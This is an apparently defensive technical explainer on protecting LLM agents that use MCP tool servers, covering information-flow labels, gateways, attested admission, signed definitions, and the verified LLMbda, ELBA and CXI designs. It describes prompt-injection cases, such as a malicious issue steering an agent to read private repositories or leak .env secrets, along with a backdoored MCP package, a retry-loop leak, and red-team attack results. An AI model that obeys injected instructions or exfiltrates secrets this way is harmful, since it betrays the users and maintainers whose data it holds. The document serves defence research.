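An attacker who takes over an honest company's server inherits its address, certificate and reputation. The attacker may also get the credentials that customers have given the server, such as the token that lets a GitHub server open private repositories. An attacker can gain the same advantages by adding malicious code to a library the server uses.

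A client may be less protected when an attacker controls a trusted company's tool server than when the server is unknown. If the developer had good reasons to trust the company, the client may accept the server's hints and labels without checking them, as the specification allows. The attacker can then send instructions that the runtime treats as trusted.

Documented cases of this kind are harder to find among MCP servers. The publisher of `postmark-mcp` made the change itself, and Asana's leak came from a bug, so neither counts. The scarcity of documented cases doesn't show that the risk is small, because an attacker who keeps the tool definitions unchanged and answers calls normally leaves customers with little to notice.

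### Labels that the client or a gateway assigns

The most direct remedy is to stop using the server's declarations. Microsoft's labelling gateway makes this possible, because a developer on the client's side writes its label functions and policies. The gateway also gives the client a tool for evaluating the policies. For `translate`, two rules would be enough:

- The label on the translation is the join of the call's label, the label on the text and (untrusted, public).
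- The client may send the text only if the translation company is among its permitted readers.

Every tool that a third party runs is a sink in the sense that its operator sees the arguments, so the second rule applies even to tools that only read.

With these rules, false hints and labels have no effect, and the rules still work if the company turns hostile or an attacker takes over its server. The company can still misuse or mistranslate text it was allowed to receive. The developer also has to trust the gateway and write correct rules, and a rule that queries the server still depends on the server's answer.

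GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, takes a similar approach in its experimental label support. The client contains the policies, which so far cover only some of the tools on GitHub's MCP server and none on other servers.

Writing rules for every tool is slow, so a client could instead accept a server's labels but set a ceiling on how permissive they may be, as APPA does for casts. The developer sets one ceiling for each server, and the client computes

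accepted label = claimed label ⊔ ceiling ⊔ labels on the call and its arguments

If the ceiling for `translate` is (untrusted, public), a false claim of "trusted" has no effect. The last term matters as much as the ceiling because, without it, the company could label the translation of a private file as public, and the agent could publish it.

A server can then make a label stricter than the client's own calculation, but never looser. Accepting a stricter label can't cause a leak, even if the server's operator is hostile, though a hostile operator could label everything private to stop the agent from posting comments. As in APPA, a ceiling that permits public results can't stop a server from labelling its own private data public. This problem affects a GitHub server with access to both public and private repositories.

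### Samos and container limits

Samos, the gateway from Ntousakis, gives each tool one high or low level for the data it reads and another for the places it writes to. It also keeps a level for the whole session and updates it after each call.

Ntousakis shows how this would stop the attack on GitHub's server. When the agent lists the issues in a public repository, the gateway marks the session as low. One of the issues contains malicious instructions to open a private repository. Samos blocks the agent from opening it because the session is low and the repository is high. FIDES would have let the agent read the private data but stopped it from posting that data publicly. Blocking the read keeps the private data out of the model's context, but it also prevents the agent from using a private file to investigate a public issue.

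The tool's developer supplies the security levels as annotations, and an administrator can correct them. If no one corrects them, a hostile developer can mark a sink as "high" and receive secrets. Samos also doesn't track integrity, so an attacker can make the agent deface a public README as long as no private data is involved.

Optional annotations list the files, network addresses, programs, environment variables and libraries that a tool needs. Ntousakis proposes turning these lists into container settings, so a tool that only adds numbers would get no network or file access. The container limits what the tool can do even if its operator is hostile. But this works only for servers that the developer runs, and someone has to refuse a tool whose annotations list more than it needs.

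This works only if all traffic passes through the gateway. A user who adds a server directly to the client's configuration bypasses it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision also removes sessions from the protocol, so a gateway like Samos now needs another way to tell which calls belong to the same conversation. If it groups calls wrongly, it may check a call against another conversation's level.

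### Proving which server is on the other end

Attested admission lets a client check a server's credentials before using it. In the system that Metere describes, the server publishes a small signed document with its identity, its publisher and the level of sensitive data it may handle. The client makes several checks, including these:

1. The client's own settings list the key that signed the document, and the key hasn't expired.
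2. The settings allow this key to vouch for the level in the document.
3. The signature is valid.
4. The level is at least as high as the client requires for this server.
5. If the document lists permitted addresses, the server's address is one of them.

The client then checks each tool call against a fixed list of tools for that server. The triage agent could allow only `read_issue` and `post_comment`, so a misled model could not call the server's many other tools.

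The second check is also a ceiling, but instead of limiting result labels, it stops a server from claiming permission to handle data that is too sensitive for it. The required level comes from the client's settings for that server, not from the labels on the data in a particular call, so the system would still need to check the labels on the arguments.

Metere, whose company develops the system, tested it with attacks that a small language model wrote. The system refused all 27,025 altered tool names and all 14,378 forged documents. This is useful evidence that the code works as intended, but it isn't surprising, since the system requires an exact match for names and a valid signature for documents. Metere acknowledges that an admitted server can still misbehave within its permitted tools, a harder problem that the tests don't cover.

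The system was originally built to connect an agent to Google's mail, calendar and file servers, but Google doesn't publish the signed document. The client therefore skips the document check for these servers and relies on its own signed extension and the list of tools, with the list providing most of the protection.

Pinning a tool's definition helps the client detect changes. When the developer approves a tool, the client stores a fingerprint of its name, description, schema, hints and policy. If the definition later differs, the client blocks the tool until someone reviews it. Small corrections to the wording also trigger a review, which can tire reviewers, as frequent approval prompts do.

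Signatures add proof of who issued a tool definition. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing tool definitions and messages and giving agents digital identities. The proposal is an individual draft in the archive of the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an internet standard.

Neither method covers the code behind the definition. Users of `postmark-mcp` would have needed to pin the package itself. Pinning version 1.0.15 and reviewing each update could have avoided the backdoor, but someone who first installed 1.0.16 would have pinned the malicious version. A client can't pin the code on a remote server in this way.

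| Remedy | What it proves about identity | What it constrains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and policies from the client or a gateway | Nothing | What the agent sends, and how the runtime treats results | Misuse of data that the server may receive |
| Ceiling on a server's labels | Nothing | How permissive the labels on results can be | Private data labelled public, if the ceiling allows it |
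| Samos with containers | Nothing | Flows between high and low tools, and a local tool's access | Attacks on integrity, and misuse by remote operators |
| Attested admission | That an accepted key vouches for the server | Which servers and tools the agent can use | Misbehaviour by an admitted tool |
| Pinned definitions | Nothing | Changes to a tool's definition | Changes to the code behind it |
| Signed definitions | Who signed the definition | Alterations by anyone without the key | A bad definition from the signer or from someone who stole the key |

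If an attacker compromises an honest operator, proof of identity helps little, because the attacker controls the server that the proof identifies. Metere's signed documents can't yet expire or be withdrawn individually, so the client's owner would have to remove the server or its signing key from the settings. Labels and containers still limit the damage, because they don't depend on who controls the server.

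### Is there a standard for labels in MCP?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no standard for information-flow labels. The July revision's list of changes includes no trust or sensitivity labels, and a draft of the next revision on the MCP site doesn't add any. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal for labels and policies.

Developers at GitHub and OpenAI wrote the most relevant formal proposal, Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) 1913, on trust and sensitivity annotations. The author's summary in the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862* describes annotations on requests and results. A server could use them to mark data as sensitive or private, record where it came from, and label individual items in a mixed result such as a list of search hits. The proposal also contains rules for keeping these annotations on data as it moves through an agent's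 session.

SEP-1913 is still a draft. An interest group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic is discussing it alongside other proposals, but the group can only make recommendations. The Model Context Protocol project's charter for the group lists whether results should carry annotations at all as an open question. A Python SDK for the proposal, submitted by kapil8811 in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, was still waiting for approval in April 2026.

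The blog post on tool annotations suggests a test that makes label proposals harder to accept. An annotation that is useful only when it is true amounts to a contract, and the post argues that contracts belong in the authorisation system, the transport or the runtime. A label that lets untrusted text count as trusted fails this test, while one that only adds restrictions passes more easily because a client can safely act on it without trusting the server.

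For now, developers can use their own keys in `_meta`, as Microsoft does, but an ordinary client won't recognise them. If GitHub's server marks a result as private and the client doesn't support the key, the agent can still post the result in public.

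## Can the trusted part be made smaller or proved correct?

Developers can try to prove that the code on their own machines is correct, though they can't prove anything about code on another company's server. Several projects in 2026 attempt such proofs with Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies each step of a mathematical proof. People use "verified" for quite different results, so the first thing to establish is what a proof covers.

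### What "verified" can mean

**A proof about a model of the system** covers a mathematical description of the agent and its runtime. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), for example, compares an agent whose language model an attacker can mislead with a reference agent that always follows its plan, under the same monitor. Most of the designs it finds insecure fail because the monitor allows an injected call that the reference agent could not make. Such a proof can expose a bad design, but a programmer can still implement a good design incorrectly, for example by comparing labels alphabetically, as reported in pull request 5331.

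**A proof about the code that runs** could rule out that comparison if it covers the function in question, but such proofs often cover only part of a system. *PerMIT* (2026), which concerns agents with persistent memory, has Lean proofs about an executable interpreter for a single user. They do not cover its federated protocol or its probability bounds.

Evidence that security labels are accurate comes from tests, access records and reviews. A proof about an interpreter cannot establish that `.env` contains a password or that the maintainers want to keep it private.

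### How the LLMbda calculus labels data and conversations

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the most complete proof about running code. The paper presents the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents that first appeared in February 2026 and was revised in July. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions, with operations for exchanging messages with a language model.

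In the simplest version, a label is a set that may contain U for untrusted and S for secret. The join of two labels is their union. The malicious issue has the label {U} and `.env` has {S}, so their join is {U, S}.

Every value carries a label, and so does the conversation with the model. Four operations act on the conversation:

- `send` adds a message, and the conversation's label rises to include the message's label.
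- `recv` gets the model's reply. If the reply is code, the interpreter runs it with the conversation's label as its program-counter label, so everything that the code computes inherits that label.
- `fork` works on a temporary copy of the conversation and then discards the copy.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

A developer can build a quarantined model from these operations by forking the conversation, clearing the copy and asking a question there. The answer is labeled untrusted, and the main conversation never contains the stranger's text. CaMeL and FIDES build this separation into their architecture, whereas LLMbda leaves it to the developer of each program.

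Control flow needs one more rule. Suppose a program sends the model the message "remember: yes" only if `.env` contains a production key. If the key is missing, the program sends nothing, but the model's later replies would still reveal that the key is missing. LLMbda therefore stops the run with an error when a secret branch would change a conversation whose label is less strict than the branch's.

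Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter lacks this protection for variables. A variable that a secret branch leaves unchanged keeps its public label, which is the fault described earlier with `note`. They also report that inserting an untrusted value into text makes it trusted in CaMeL, so the string-formatting mistake in the invented interpreter also occurs in a real one.

CaMeL also leaks information outside its interpreter. When its policy blocks a plan, an ordinary Python loop requests another, and no label records that the block may have depended on a secret. Each attempt can reveal one bit, so 48 well-chosen attempts would be enough to extract the random eight-character password from the earlier example. Garby and colleagues are promoting a rival design, but each of these faults is specific enough to check in CaMeL's published code.

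### What the noninterference theorem guarantees

The main theorem is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. "Probabilistic" means it compares the chances of different outcomes, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time. "Termination-insensitive" means a secret may still influence whether a run finishes.

Choose an observer who can see only data up to a certain label, *m*. Two starting states are indistinguishable to this observer if they differ only in data with other labels. For each starting state, list the probability of every final result that the observer could see. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or stop at a policy check. The theorem guarantees that the two lists are compatible, meaning that a third list ω exists with

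P₁(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and P₂(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every visible result *q*, and Σ ω(*q*) ≤ 1

Suppose the triage agent can post one of two comments, and the password in `.env` is either A or B. These probabilities are invented:

| Visible result | Password A | Password B, allowed | Password B, ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fixed in the next release" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "Please send more details" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
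| No result, because the run does not finish | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The smallest possible ω takes the larger probability in each row of comments. For the allowed case, the total is 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90, so the lists are compatible. For the case the theorem rules out, the total is 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20, which is more than 1. If every run finishes, compatible lists must be identical.

The theorem also limits how far the visible results can differ. The statistical distance between the two lists is at most the average of their probabilities of not finishing, which is 0.15 in the allowed case. That distance leaves out unfinished runs, but someone who notices that the agent posted nothing also learns something. A scheduler that restarts the agent after every failure could repeat the leak, much as CaMeL's retry loop does.

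The same theorem covers integrity. If the observer sees only trusted data, the theorem guarantees that an attacker's text cannot influence results labelled trusted, except by affecting whether the run finishes.

To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs. Whenever a computation acquires a label that the observer can't see, this version skips it and returns an empty value. They then prove three facts:

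1. The skipping version gives every visible result at least as high a probability as the real one.
2. It gives the same probabilities for any two indistinguishable starting states.
3. Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

The skipping version therefore supplies the list ω. The argument applies to every program in the language, including code that a model writes during the run, and does not depend on how well the model resists injection.

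### What Lean has checked

The interpreter and the whole proof are written in Lean. Garby and colleagues also prove that the interpreter's results have the probabilities that the calculus prescribes. To do this, they treat the language model as a table of answers chosen at random in advance, with one answer for each possible conversation at each step. In a live run, the interpreter instead gets its answers from a model over the network.

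This is a much closer link between proof and program than a separate implementation of a published design could offer. A developer still has to trust several things:

- Lean's proof checker, along with the three logical axioms that the proofs use
- Lean's compiler and runtime system, which turn the interpreter into a running program
- the network code that contacts the model, which Lean marks as `unsafe` and which the proofs treat as an unknown function
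- the model service, whose answers must depend only on the conversation it receives
- the definitions in the theorem, which have to express the property that the developer wants

The condition on the model service could fail in practice. If a provider gave its model access to earlier conversations, `clear` would empty the interpreter's copy but not the provider's. A secret from a forked conversation could then influence a later answer that the interpreter labels as public.

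The length of the proof is a poor measure of how much people must trust. One of its files has more than 12,000 lines, but Lean checks them, so nobody has to read them. To know what the theorem covers, a reader needs the definitions, which include 19 rules for running programs and 29 for deciding when two states are indistinguishable. These definitions are small enough for a careful reader to check by hand, as Anderson's panel required of a reference monitor.

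The largest gap concerns tools, because Garby and colleagues assume that all data sources are inside the program. In their experiments, eleven banking tools are LLMbda functions that act on a simulated bank account. A real `read_issue` would have to contact GitHub through code outside the calculus, and the theorem would not cover that code or the label it assigned.

### Endorsement in LLMbda

Programs can relax an integrity label with the `endorse` operation. A second theorem guarantees that endorsing untrusted data never removes a secret label, so an attacker can't use `endorse` to turn secret data into public data.

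The theorem guarantees that the secret label stays in place, but the label protects the secret only at sinks that check for it. Prudentia's sending tools skip that check in a trusted context, so endorsing a malicious email can still leak secrets.

`endorse` also has no effect in code that runs under an untrusted program-counter label. So an attacker who uses a malicious issue to get the model to write `endorse` gains nothing, unless an earlier endorsement has already made the issue's text trusted. Garby and colleagues suggest a wrapper that marks endorsed data and refuses to endorse it again, but they have not yet formally defined what it guarantees.

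The test agent, Randori, first tries out its plan on artificial data, where errors can't reveal anything, and then runs the finished plan on the real account. On the banking part of AgentDojo, with GPT-5.2 and no attacks, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs, while CaMeL completed 32 without its policies and 18 with them. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can endorse data, so the difference does not measure the benefit of the proof. The runs also covered only 16 different tasks, and the confidence intervals are wide.

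Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori had endorsed the file, as the task required. A correct interpreter can't prevent this, because the user has asked the agent to trust a document that the attacker controls.

### Typed programs on an existing Haskell library

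*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, first version May 2026) describes ELBA, a system in which the model writes programs in Haskell. Because Haskell is an established language, ELBA doesn't need a new interpreter. A Haskell function's type shows what kinds of outside effect the function can have.

For the triage agent, a developer might offer the model these functions:

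```
readIssue   :: IssueNumber -> DC Text
readFile    :: Path -> DC Text
postComment :: IssueNumber -> Text -> DC ()
```

`DC` marks computations that must obey label rules. When the developer's program calls the agent, ELBA does the following:

1. It sends the model the task, the available functions and the type that the answer must have.
2. The model returns a Haskell program.
3. The type checker examines the program. If the program calls Haskell's ordinary file-writing function, whose type is `IO` and not `DC`, the checker rejects it, and the model tries again.
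4. ELBA runs the accepted program.

LIO, a Haskell library for information-flow control that predates language-model agents, decides at run time whether a particular comment may go out. It keeps a current label, much like the context label in FIDES, and raises it whenever the program reads something. If the program reads `.env` and then calls `postComment`, LIO blocks the call. The type checker only ensures that the program can't bypass LIO.

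A generated program may also call the agent again with data it has just read, so the agent can change its plan partway through. The new call's type must fit its place in the program, so the call can be more restricted than its parent but not less. LIO can also run such a call in isolation and return a sealed, labelled result, as a quarantined model would. The inner agent, however, may use tools, which a quarantined model may not, because LIO checks each tool call against what that agent has read.

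Zhou and colleagues prove that if Haskell's types guarantee a property for ordinary programs, the same property holds for programs that call agents. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that gets a program from the LLM, checks its type and runs it. It is a pen-and-paper proof about a model of the language, and it assumes the guarantee for ordinary Haskell.

ELBA changes the trusted computing base as follows:

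| Component | Change | What the developer relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A label-tracking interpreter written for agents | Leaves | LIO does this work |
| Retry loops around the agent | Leave, if written under the same types | The type checker restricts them like other code |
| Haskell's type checker, compiler and runtime system | Enter | They reject forbidden programs and run the rest correctly |
| Safe Haskell, a restricted form of the language | Enters | It excludes functions that can hide outside effects |
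| LIO | Enters | It combines and compares labels correctly |
| A link to tools in other languages | Enters, if the tools aren't in Haskell | It passes on calls and results unchanged |
| Tool code, labels and policies | Stay | They match what the tools do and what the data is |

The new trusted base is probably larger than a small interpreter because it includes a compiler. But CaMeL's interpreter already depends on all of Python, so the developer replaces one large language system with another. Haskell's types and LIO have also been used and studied as security tools for years, unlike a new interpreter for agents.

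Tool code can still contain bugs that a type checker misses. ELBA's file-access example requires a special `Path` value, and the type checker rejects an ordinary string such as "/etc/passwd". The library function that builds a `Path` must follow symbolic links and reject any result outside the permitted folder, but the type checker would not detect a missing check. Anthropic's Git server lacked this check.

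On the Slack part of AgentDojo, all four models resisted every attack even without policies, so the standard test could not show whether enforcement worked. Zhou and colleagues then simulated a model that always obeys the attacker by replacing a sub-agent's whole prompt with the attacker's text. Up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, but ELBA stopped all 735 for each model when policies were in place.

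Enforcement reduced the share of tasks completed during these attacks from 67–76% to 40–48%. Without attacks, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks under its policies, compared with 4 to 6 for CaMeL. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mostly because it queries the model again as data arrives. Retries after type errors took only 3.4% of the time, and only 0.26% of runs failed because the model never produced a valid program.

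### Where earlier systems put their trust

Operating-system and language designers faced the same choice long before AI agents. HiStar (Zeldovich et al., 2006) is an operating system that enforces labels in its kernel, and no code outside the kernel is fully trusted. Flume (Krohn et al., 2007) runs as a separate monitoring process on Linux. Existing programs are easier to port to Flume than to HiStar, but Flume's users must also trust Linux. JFlow (Myers, 1999), which became Jif, adds labels to the types in Java programs and checks most of them before a program runs. Its users must trust the compiler and the Java runtime.

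An agent runtime built as a Python library on Linux has a trusted base more like Flume's than HiStar's. Agent Framework's `security.py` has only 705 statements, but its guarantee also depends on Python, the operating system and every library in the same process.

Earlier work also showed that labels themselves can leak information. Suppose a program labels a harmless note as secret if `.env` contains a production key, and as untrusted otherwise. Anyone who can check whether the note is secret learns whether the file contains a key. Garby and colleagues point out that an early rule for such checks is safe with two labels but fails with more. In LLMbda, the answer to "may this value flow to label *l*?" carries at least the label *l*, which prevents the leak. The flaw in the early rule is hard to find by testing because the rule works in the simplest case.

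### A gate in front of each action

Another approach leaves the agent largely as it is and concentrates on the moment before a tool call. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, describes a gate, CXI, that asks whether each part of a proposed action has the authority to be there. The developer classifies every argument of every sink:

- A protected field, such as a file path or a recipient, can change what the action does. Untrusted text may supply its value only through a validator that approves it for that particular field.
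- An opaque slot, such as the body of a comment, may contain untrusted text, which gains no authority from being there.
- An effect-bearing payload, such as a patch or a shell command, needs approval for the exact change it will make.

If a stranger reports a typo in the README, the triage agent described so far can't call `write_file` to fix it, because its context is untrusted. CXI could allow the correction by using two validators. One would approve the path for use only in the path field. The other would approve the exact change, specified by the repository version, the file, the old content and the new content.

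CXI records all of this in an action manifest. If anything changes after approval, the manifest no longer matches and the gate blocks the call. The gate also needs a single-use permission for the call before it lets the tool run. This prevents the runtime from approving the same action twice, though the receiving service must still recognise a repeated request if the reply gets lost.

CXI addresses authority, not secrecy. If the developer makes the comment body an opaque slot, the rules for that slot do not cover who may read the text, so the gate could admit a comment that contains the password. A triage agent would still need confidentiality labels.

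Santos-Grueiro supports the design with tests. Coding agents completed 231 of 400 tasks safely, and no unauthorised field, change or call got through. In one set of adversarial tests, models proposed unauthorised values in 196 of 300 cases and the gate blocked them all, so these tests did exercise the enforcement.

The overhead depends on who runs the model. If the developers run it themselves, they can hide untrusted text from the model while it writes a protected field. Setting this up took about 0.16 milliseconds per case, and the records for four fields used about 677 bytes. If another company runs the model, CXI needs extra exchanges with it, and complete requests in the AgentDojo tests took 9 to 15 seconds.

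The gate can be simple because many of the security decisions are written in the policy. For 24 sinks, Santos-Grueiro had to classify 149 fields and write 141 tests for the validators. The first audit of these policies found 18 problems, nine of them severe, and even a gate with no bugs would have enforced all 18. The problems included opaque slots that were too broad and payloads that could change something but weren't marked that way.

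### A false label under a verified monitor

The LLMbda theorem makes it possible to say exactly what happens when a label is wrong. Suppose the developer forgets to mark `.env` as secret:

```
let env = "DB_PASSWORD=..." in      # should be ["S"]:"DB_PASSWORD=..."
let _ = assert [] env in            # passes, because env counts as public
post_comment 42 env
```

The theorem compares starting states that differ only in data the observer can't see. When the password is labeled correctly, two states with different passwords look the same to a public observer, so the comments must not reveal which password is in the file. If the label is missing, the password counts as public, so the observer can already tell the two states apart and the theorem doesn't cover them. The interpreter then publishes the password even though the proof is correct.

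LLMbda also treats unlabelled data as trusted and public, so that developers don't have to label ordinary constants. If a developer forgets to label an issue written by a stranger, LLMbda treats it as trusted, whereas Agent Framework's June default would make it untrusted.

ELBA and CXI both depend on correct labels or classifications. If the Haskell function `readFile` gives `.env` a public label, the program still passes the type checker and LIO allows the comment. If a CXI policy classifies a shell command as an opaque slot, the gate lets an attacker's command through. Santos-Grueiro lists conditions that the gate can't establish at run time, including the correct classification of fields and a complete record of what influenced each value.

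Proving the interpreter correct still makes a false label easier to find. When a secret leaks from a runtime with an unverified interpreter, the cause could be any operation in the interpreter, or any label, policy or tool. If the interpreter is proved correct, developers can concentrate on the labels, policies and tools.

### What software can test and what people must decide

Developers can turn some of the remaining assumptions into checks:

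| Assumption | What software can check | What people must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool result has a label | Refuse results without one | Which label suits each source |
| `.env` is labelled private | Compare the label with the file's access permissions | Whether those permissions match who should see it |
| A trusted file contains no stranger's text | Look up who added the file | Whether that person copied it from somewhere else |
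| Every sink call passes the gate | Give the GitHub token only to the gate, and try other routes | Which actions count as sinks |
| The tool made the approved change | Compare the repository before and after | Whether the change was right |
| An endorsed answer is harmless | Accept only answers from a fixed list | Whether an attacker may choose from that list |
| The model service remembers nothing | Mention a marker in one conversation and ask for it in another | Whether to rely on the provider's assurances |

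These checks help only if they use information that wasn't used to produce the label. For example, comparing a label with the list of public paths that produced it cannot reveal a mistake in that list. GitHub's record of who has access to the repository would be better evidence.

Policies are easier to check than labels because software can examine them before the agent runs. *Tether* (2026) has a language model write a Lean proof that a policy satisfies a stated rule, such as keeping secret data out of the agent's context, for action sequences of any length. If the policy breaks the rule, the model searches for a sequence that shows how, and Lean confirms that the bad state is reachable. Nobody has to trust the model, because Lean checks its work. This method could reveal that a developer forgot to put a cap on `post_comment`.

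Someone still has to choose the rule, and for agents the right rule can depend on the request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 and then to summarise it. The first request needs permission to write in one comment box, and the second does not. A rule for the whole deployment has to be loose enough to allow both, while a rule for each request has to come from the user's words, which may be vague.

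The triage agent requires fairly few human decisions. `post_comment` and `write_file` have a handful of arguments between them, and the maintainers can decide which of these an outsider may influence. They also have to decide which files are private, who may read them, and whose text to trust. These decisions can go out of date when a private repository becomes public or someone adds a key to a configuration file. Software can detect the change in visibility and block the affected tools until a maintainer has reviewed their labels. It may also recognise a key in a common format, but a maintainer's note about an unannounced product has no such format to detect.
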